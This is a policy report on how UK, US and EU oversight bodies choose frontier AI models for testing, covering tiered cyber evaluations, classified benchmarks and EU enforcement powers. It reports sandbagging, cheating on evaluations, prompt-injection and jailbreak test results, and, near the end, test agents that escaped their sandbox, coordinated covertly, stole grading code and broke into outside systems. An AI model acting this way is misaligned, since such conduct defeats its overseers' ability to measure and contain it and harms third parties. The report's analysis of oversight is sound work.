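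Kimi K3 finished the cyber range "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts. If the testers had looked only for complete exploits, they would have missed a model that can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone gives it access. They could also have missed it if they had run the range only once. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of failing a single attempt and about a 35% chance of failing ten in a row.

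Quick tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the institute's short cyber tasks, but on the cyber range "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model. The institute is cautious about this comparison because it has few ranges but many short tasks.

A low score is weak evidence that a model is safe, because testers often fail to bring out everything it can do. One reason is that they limit how much computing it can use. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. In an experiment described in the AI Security Institute's trends report, staff spent two weeks improving a scaffold and raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly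 10 percentage points. A determined attacker could do the same after the model is released.

Models might also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The institute confirmed that some can do this when told to, and that its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging. It found no open reasoning about underperforming, though a few models recognised they were being tested and behaved differently. This is mildly reassuring, but the search relied on what the models wrote down and covered models from 2025 or earlier. Sandbagging would be especially damaging in a tiered system, because a model that did badly on the light tests would avoid the thorough ones.

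High scores also need checking, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An inflated score leads to some unnecessary testing, which is usually a smaller problem than missing a dangerous model.

#### Forecasts from earlier models

Forecasts are available before a model exists, so an oversight body can use them to reserve staff for the releases likely to matter. But these forecasts assume that progress will continue at its past rate. In November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded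 the faster trend.

A capability that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8-fold in a year, compared with about 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Planners who relied on the November estimate would have prepared for much weaker models than the ones that arrived in the spring.

If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, a body can also estimate when an open-weight model will match a closed model it has already tested. Kimi K3 roughly fits, averaging 17 steps on "The Last Ones" five months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16. But Kimi K3 also finished the range once, only about three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. The forecast was therefore better for its average performance than for its best attempt, and the best attempt may matter more to an attacker who can keep trying.

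Forecasts are most useful for the next flagship model from a leading company, which the institute would probably want to test anyway, and least useful for a company that suddenly does much better than expected from its past models or compute.

#### Developers' own results

Developers know their models best, have complete access to them and can test them during training. The institute asks developers for their results to help calibrate its own. An oversight body needs few resources to use these results, but the developer chooses which tests to run and what to publish.

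Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that GPT-5.5's launch hadn't led to disaster. The institute's evaluation supports part of Anthropic's account, since Mythos Preview did clearly better than earlier models, though only against undefended networks.

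For triage, a developer that exaggerates a model's danger is less of a problem than one that understates it or never looks for it. An oversight body that believes the exaggeration only tests the model sooner than necessary, but it may never test a model whose danger goes unreported. Developers can also limit what outside evaluators publish. In a parliamentary hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

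These sources of information fail for different reasons, so the institute could run deeper tests whenever any one of them gives a warning. It would miss fewer dangerous models but use more of its testing capacity on harmless ones. It still wouldn't know how many dangerous models cause no warning. To estimate that, it would have to fully test a few models that looked harmless, in place of some that looked dangerous.

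### Voluntary access and selection bias

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could end the institute's dependence on developers' consent.

In September 2026 even the institute's closest partners held models back. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

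The American government then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Even a short interruption can matter, because a pre-deployment test can't be done after the release. The interruption had nothing to do with the models' risks, and it affected the two companies that feature most in the institute's published work.

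It is harder to tell whether voluntary access normally steers the institute towards cooperative companies. All the closed models in the public record come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both worked closely with the institute. But they have also built some of the most capable models, so a body that chose purely by capability would test them often too. Neither explanation fully fits Google DeepMind, which is a leading developer and a partner of the institute, because the public list includes no test of a named Google model. Decisions about what to publish must therefore account for part of the pattern.

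The institute could make its choice of models easier to judge by publicly naming all the models it has tested and those it asked for but didn't get. It wouldn't have to reveal any results or methods. Developers might object to appearing on the second list, but the prospect of being listed would also give them a reason to cooperate.

A developer that gives the institute access learns of weaknesses it can fix and may gain credibility from an outside test. It also risks an embarrassing publication like the one about GPT-6 Astra, a risk that rivals avoid by refusing access. If publishing such findings makes developers less willing to share models, the institute will have to choose between informing the public and keeping its access.

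Voluntary access also affects how deeply the institute can test a model. To assess a model's full capabilities, the institute wants a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and permission to train the model further. It acknowledges that it often lacks permission for further training. It needs no permission for any of these with an open-weight model, so it can sometimes examine an uncooperative developer's model more thoroughly than a partner's.

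The drawback is that by then everyone else has the weights too. Kimi K3 was a partial exception. Moonshot AI offered the model as a service before its planned release of the weights, and the joint results came out four days before the planned date. This gave defenders a little warning, but hardly enough time for the company to improve the model's safeguards.

The British government still relies on persuasion. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that independent experts check how developers manage risks, and told MPs that the experts might work inside the companies. But the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes him as asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help, not as planning to compel them. In October the AI Security Institute had also said, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*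 (2026), that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help set requirements for private testing firms, which the UK's national accreditation body could then certify. With a larger pool of qualified testers, fewer models would go unexamined for lack of staff, but private firms, like the institute, would need a developer's permission to test a closed model before release.

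## How the US government chooses models to test

The US government, like the UK's institute, needs developers' consent to test models before release, because Congress hasn't made testing compulsory. It chooses models in two ways. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that specialises in codes and computer networks, decides which models are good enough at hacking to need a review. The Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) has separate agreements with developers and also studies Chinese models.

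### The repealed compute rule

In October 2023, before any state had a compute threshold, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to describe how they protected the model against theft and report the results of their safety tests. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Probably no released model had passed 10^26 operations by then, so nobody found out how well the rule would have worked. California and New York later used the 10^26 threshold in their own laws.

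Trump's order uses a capability indicator instead, which measures danger more directly but can't be applied until there is a model to test. A developer could tell from its own plans whether Biden's rule covered it, but it can't tell whether Trump's order does, because the government keeps the threshold secret.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump's order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the test and procedure that Section 3 calls for.

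The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, jointly develop a "classified benchmarking process" to test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director decides whether a model is above the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's results.

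The procedure begins when a developer asks the government whether a model in development is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Early access is meant to protect critical infrastructure. For example, a local utility could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its systems before attackers can use the same model to exploit them. The order sets no minimum time between the release to partners and the release to the public.

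Participation is voluntary, so the NSA doesn't have to search for candidates, but it can review a model under this procedure only if the developer comes forward. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to identify the risks. Thirty days is tight, since the UK institute's three tiers of testing would take longer than that if run one after another.

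The criterion also covers only the danger from hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below the order's threshold even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Trump wrote into the order that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to the legal journal Just Security, he couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

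### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that officials had completed the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the final version to those three companies as well as Meta, Nvidia and a few others, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The officials didn't let anyone photograph it, so the companies have been relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

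Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare. Withholding the framework goes further than the order requires. The Next Web points out that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework isn't.

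Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous sources briefed on the August meetings. They told Axios, for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September a source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling developers "you know what I mean". The classified benchmark may supply the missing detail for hacking, but the order doesn't provide for a similar test of other risks.

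That may be enough for now for the companies with the best models. A company slightly behind them has more trouble, particularly if it wasn't invited to the briefing and has never seen the definition. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. The list of companies invited to the August meetings may therefore be a better guide to who is covered than the definition.

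#### Open-weight models

Nolan observes that excluding open models leaves out the ones that Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This changes little in practice, because a Chinese company was never likely to give the NSA an unreleased model. The exclusion matters more for American open-weight models, whose developers might well have cooperated before releasing the weights, which can't be withdrawn afterwards.

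Some American developers of open-weight models don't welcome the exemption either. According to Nolan, they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

#### Timing

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. According to Axios, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs during the review, and the developer's employees have limited access. Developers use models internally long before these precautions apply.

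Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced July's Hugging Face break-in to early May, when agents in tests of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A 30-day review just before launch would probably have missed this early behaviour. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting pre-release incidents, so outsiders can't compare the government's choice of models with developers' track records.

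### Which models the government has reviewed

The government restricted three models before the framework was ready. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls limit foreigners' access to American technology. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute, described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The controls removed both models from public access altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

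Two weeks later the government let some American companies use Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, having dropped its plan for an open launch at the government's request. The White House cleared the two Anthropic models after a cyber review (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*). On 8 July news came that the White House had also approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6. The restrictions had lasted less than three weeks for Anthropic and less than two for OpenAI.

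The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic seven weeks before the deadline for the classified threshold. Officials probably relied on what was already known about the company's models. The UK institute, for instance, had published its results for Mythos Preview in April.

A dispute with Anthropic may also have influenced the government. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and was trying in court to designate it a "supply chain risk". But the government also delayed OpenAI's model without any such dispute, which suggests that capability was the main reason. The dispute could still help explain why Anthropic got a legal order while OpenAI got a request.

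The government doesn't appear to have published a list of the models it has reviewed since August. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are likely to be among them, because the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI in September not to share them with the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. The request doesn't show whether the NSA designated any of them, or whether the agencies tested them under the framework or the Commerce Department's agreements.

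#### Voluntary in name

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article and the article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He argues that any developer that saw what happened to Anthropic has a strong reason to agree to whatever the government asks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news", but the company complied.

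Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that a president can act like this in secret, without authority from Congress. A president could block one company's model while approving a competitor's, or choose trusted partners for political reasons. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

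Some people who want less regulation are also critical. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who expects a "far more arbitrary and burdensome" system than Biden's.

This pressure has one advantage for triage, because the threat of export controls makes it riskier for a developer with something to hide to refuse a test. But developers don't know exactly what would lead the government to use that threat, so they can't tell which requests they can safely refuse.

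### Arguments about the secret threshold

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark. Trump's stated aims are general: avoiding "overly burdensome regulation", protecting American technology from adversaries and preparing government and private systems for attack. In its comments to Axios and in September, the White House said only that it was working with industry on the next steps. Still, there are two good arguments for secrecy.

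A secret test is harder to game, because a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. Public tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Commerce centre found this when it tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). The model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. The centre also ran its own set of tests, which it had fixed in advance and which included unpublished tasks, and there the model performed like one from eight months earlier. On a public software benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 79%, but on an unpublished one the scores were 44% and 60%.

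Secrecy also keeps dangerous information from attackers. A realistic hacking test may contain methods that work against real systems and could reveal the NSA's own hacking capabilities. A public list of models just above the threshold would help attackers identify which ones are worth stealing.

Both arguments are stronger for the tasks than for the rest of the system. A university can keep its exam questions secret and still publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals procedure. Similarly, the NSA could disclose which skills it measures and how many models it has designated, and name those models once they are on the market, without revealing the tasks.

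The choice of test matters a great deal, and nobody outside the government can examine it. The table shows four models' scores on two cyber benchmarks in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The ExploitBench scores include partial credit for progress towards an exploit. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult "capture the flag" tasks.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |
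| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |

A 50% threshold would cover only Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. On CTF-Archive, it would also cover GPT-5.5, which scored higher than Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 would miss the threshold by less than two percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about three. A developer in that position would want to know which test the NSA used and how it treats close results, and the public would want to know whether it treats every company's close results the same way.

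In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order is slightly ambiguous on this point, since "such a determination" might refer only to the threshold, but it names nobody else to judge individual models.

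The federation proposes an outside check by federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have experts in AI and cybersecurity, secure facilities and existing government contracts, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The outside check would probably catch technical errors without revealing secrets, but it would take up part of a 30-day review. The centres work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

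The federation also wants the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, to publish criteria for trusted partners. There is little reason to keep these criteria secret, because knowing how to qualify for early access doesn't help a hospital or a bank game a hacking benchmark.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had made agreements in 2024, which CAISI has since updated, so five developers now give it access to models before release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

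Developers often supply the centre with model versions that have weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The centre's work covers some of what the executive order leaves out. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre leads unclassified evaluations and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also tests open-weight models, which the framework excludes. To study GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers.

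However, it is unclear how the centre and the NSA divide the work. The centre is supposed to be the industry's main point of contact for testing, but in September sources told Axios that companies still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models.

The centre hasn't published a rule for choosing American models, and most of its 40 or so evaluations remain private. Apart from early joint tests with the UK institute, its main published studies are about Chinese models.

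| Published | Model | Developer | The centre's view of its capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Behind the best US models on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Most capable Chinese model the centre had tested |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
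| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, but well behind the best models |

#### The DeepSeek study of 2025

The centre said its first study was a response to Trump's AI Action Plan, a July 2025 policy document that directed it to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also describes DeepSeek as a leading developer that had helped make Chinese models much more popular, with downloads of its models up nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

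The centre used 19 public and private benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The differences in security were much greater. In one test, the centre hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents were working with. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model abandoned their task to follow those instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. When the centre used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the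 American models did.

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make the results wrong, but the study was designed to compare American and "adversary" AI. An institute that wanted to know which open-weight models were easiest to misuse would have compared models from several countries and examined the American gpt-oss just as closely.

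#### The Kimi K2 Thinking study

CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot AI released it, under the same order from the Action Plan. *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* gives no separate reason for choosing the model, but it opens with the finding that this was the most capable Chinese model at its release.

The centre tested Kimi K2 Thinking on eight capability benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, and compared the results with those of three American and three DeepSeek models. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 74%. On one set of mathematics problems, it scored 93% and GPT-5 scored 92%. Overall, the centre called Kimi K2 Thinking a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

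In a test of censorship, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

Few people used the model at first. A month after release, it had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

#### Measuring the lag

The centre often describes a Chinese model as a number of months behind the best American ones. To calculate this, it treats models like students taking an exam. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and the probability that the model succeeds is

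p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. It scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance.

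The centre then checks when the best American models reached V4 Pro's level, which was about eight months earlier. The lag differs by subject. Overall, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from six months earlier, but in hacking it matched one from only four months earlier.

Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to eight months, one would match it between August and December. The framework doesn't cover such a model, so the Commerce centre would have to notice it.

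### National origin, capability or adoption

In its published studies, the centre selects models first by national origin. The Action Plan directed it to study Chinese models, and its mandate covers "adversary" systems and the adoption of foreign systems. It doesn't appear to have published a comparable study of a European open-weight model or of gpt-oss. Gpt-oss was more capable than some of the Chinese models and initially more popular than Kimi K2 Thinking.

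Among Chinese models, capability seems to matter most. After the first study, the centre mostly chose the strongest Chinese model at the time, and these models came from three developers. Adoption can't explain the choice of Kimi K2 Thinking, because the centre tested it before anyone could know how popular it would be, and it did not become popular. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight models, yet the centre used one only for comparison when it tested Kimi for censorship. DeepSeek is the exception, since its sudden popularity in 2025 evidently helped to attract attention.

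National origin is a reasonable criterion for some questions. A model from a company controlled by a rival government could contain a hidden backdoor or favour that government's views, and a procurement office would want to know. It is a poor criterion for hacking risks, because a criminal can misuse an American open-weight model just as easily as a Chinese one of the same ability. If the centre studies only Chinese open-weight models in depth, it will miss any American one that is equally dangerous.

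This bias in selection doesn't seem to have carried over into the results, since the centre has published findings that favour Chinese models. The 2025 study reported that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. But in May 2026 the centre reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

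### The halt in publication

The centre published its study of Kimi K3, written jointly with the UK institute, on 23 July 2026. In August, according to ABC News, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports on AI systems. It has since resumed some publishing. By early December NIST had listed draft guidance from the centre on measuring how much AI helps people with difficult tasks, and practices for handling incidents during training and testing. But the Kimi K3 study was still the latest model study on the list.

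In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The centre was already in a weak position, with a small budget and no permanent leader. Its director in April, Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, lost the job after four days, according to Axios. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well.

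Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement. There is no public evidence that it has altered a result or told the centre which model to test. However, it asked in September to delay the UK's access, which shows that it is willing to intervene in testing.

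The centre stopped publishing at about the time officials finished the framework, and its staff may simply have moved to classified work on American models. But outsiders would also see no publications if the centre had tested a model and found something embarrassing to its developer or to the administration.

Without published studies, they also can't check the centre's choice of models. Nobody could have noticed that the centre favoured the strongest Chinese models and neglected American open-weight ones if it hadn't named the models it studied. Joint studies like the one on Kimi K3 offer some protection, since the White House would find it harder to suppress a result that the British government also has.

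## The EU AI Office's first requests to developers

Unlike the safety institutes in the UK and the US, the AI Office can compel a developer to answer questions or hand over a model for testing. In its first four months with these powers, it has publicly used only the power to ask questions. In August 2026 it wrote to more than 30 companies, most of which had told it too little. In October it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

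### The enforcement ladder

The AI Act gives the Commission, and the AI Office within it, a series of increasingly severe powers over providers of general-purpose models.

| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | When it needs information to assess compliance | Supply documents and answers by a deadline |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | When the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Give access to the model, including source code if asked |
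| Order to reduce risk (Article 93) | When an evaluation has raised a serious concern about systemic risk | Carry out the measures |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Limit the model's availability in the EU or take it off the market |
| Fine (Article 101) | When the provider has intentionally or negligently broken the rules or failed to comply with an earlier step | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

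The Commission doesn't need to suspect a violation before it sends an information request, so it can question many companies with little effort and then decide which to examine further. Article 91 of the AI Act requires each request to state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

An evaluation takes much more work than a request. The AI Office has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

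Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can order a provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties without testing the provider's model. But it can order measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given it serious grounds for concern. The AI Office's ability to order changes to a dangerous model therefore depends partly on having staff or outside experts available to test it. Oddly, the article does not require an evaluation before a recall, although a court would probably expect strong evidence for one. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

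The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a letter without going through every other enforcement step, such as testing its models. Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for failing to answer or refusing access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* text sets the same maximum of 3% for every kind of violation, or €15 million if that is higher. The €15 million figure is higher for any provider with turnover below €500 million, and for one with turnover of €50 million it amounts to 30%. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

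### The August requests

Reports give different dates for the first requests because the news came out in stages. The AI Office sent them on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. On 26 August, Commissioner Virkkunen told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The Commission discussed the requests at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to a Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Other outlets covered them that day, including Boursorama in *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

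The number of recipients is also slightly unclear. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv gives the same figure for the copyright questions alone. Both can be right if nearly every recipient got questions about copyright and a few also got questions about safety. This fits Mätzler's account, in which providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties.

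The Commission didn't name the recipients. Virkkunen confirmed only that they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the Commission wanted to know how these companies protect their models, online and physically, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

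According to Virkkunen, the Commission sent the copyright questions to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission's own account therefore confirms that it targeted companies that had disclosed too little, though some of them may have taken part in other voluntary talks and only failed to publish the summary.

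Companies that had talked to the AI Office were also less likely to receive the safety questions. Virkkunen said the questions didn't go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports, citing Agence Europe, that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office. By mid-September the Commission still hadn't said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request, only that it was in close contact with both.

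Choosing this way took little work, because the AI Office could check a company's website for the training-data summary and its own inbox for a reply, without estimating how dangerous anyone's model was. But the method selects for missing paperwork more than for risk. A small company that had never heard of the summary could get a letter, and a leading developer with a serious security problem could avoid one by answering emails.

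Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In other areas of EU law, such as competition, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but it must follow up with a formal decision before it can fine a company for not replying. The AI Act doesn't make this distinction, and its wording allows a fine for not answering the first letter. According to Euractiv, though, the Commission would still send another request before fining a company that hadn't replied.

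### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The code of practice that helps providers show compliance has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for providers of models with systemic risk. According to Lawfare, signatories can expect increased trust under the Commission's guidelines, while other providers should expect more requests for information and should give more detailed answers. The Commission must also consider a provider's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* page allows the AI Office to monitor whether signatories keep their commitments.

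Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show in another way that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The main Chinese developers weren't on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025.

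The AI Office has good reason to question non-signatories more, even if their models are no more dangerous, because it knows less about them. A signatory with a systemic-risk model agrees to send the office its safety framework and a report on each such model. A company that hasn't signed has the same legal duties but no agreed format for showing how it meets them.

However, signing the code is weak evidence that a developer's models are safe. Borak links that summer's hacking incidents to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the code, and Meta, which hadn't. Three companies are too few for a comparison, and developers with very capable models have more opportunities for such accidents. But the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that an oversight body shouldn't examine a company less closely just because it has signed.

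In May 2026 Lawfare had suggested that the AI Office could begin by asking all signatories to show how they were keeping their commitments. This would have given the office a baseline for comparing companies and exposed gaps early. The office instead skipped companies it already knew well, which saved staff time but meant relying on what those companies chose to tell it informally. It later decided that the informal information from OpenAI and Anthropic wasn't enough.

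### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident that prompted most of the later scrutiny began in May 2026, when agents in OpenAI's tests started leaving notes for one another. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. On 19 July, five agents used other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change the test's settings and retrieve the private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi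 Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

OpenAI disclosed the attack in July and called it a "warning shot". On 5 September, it confirmed that its agents had also used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Six days later, researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language (all dates are from KIberblick).

In a similar incident that summer, one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

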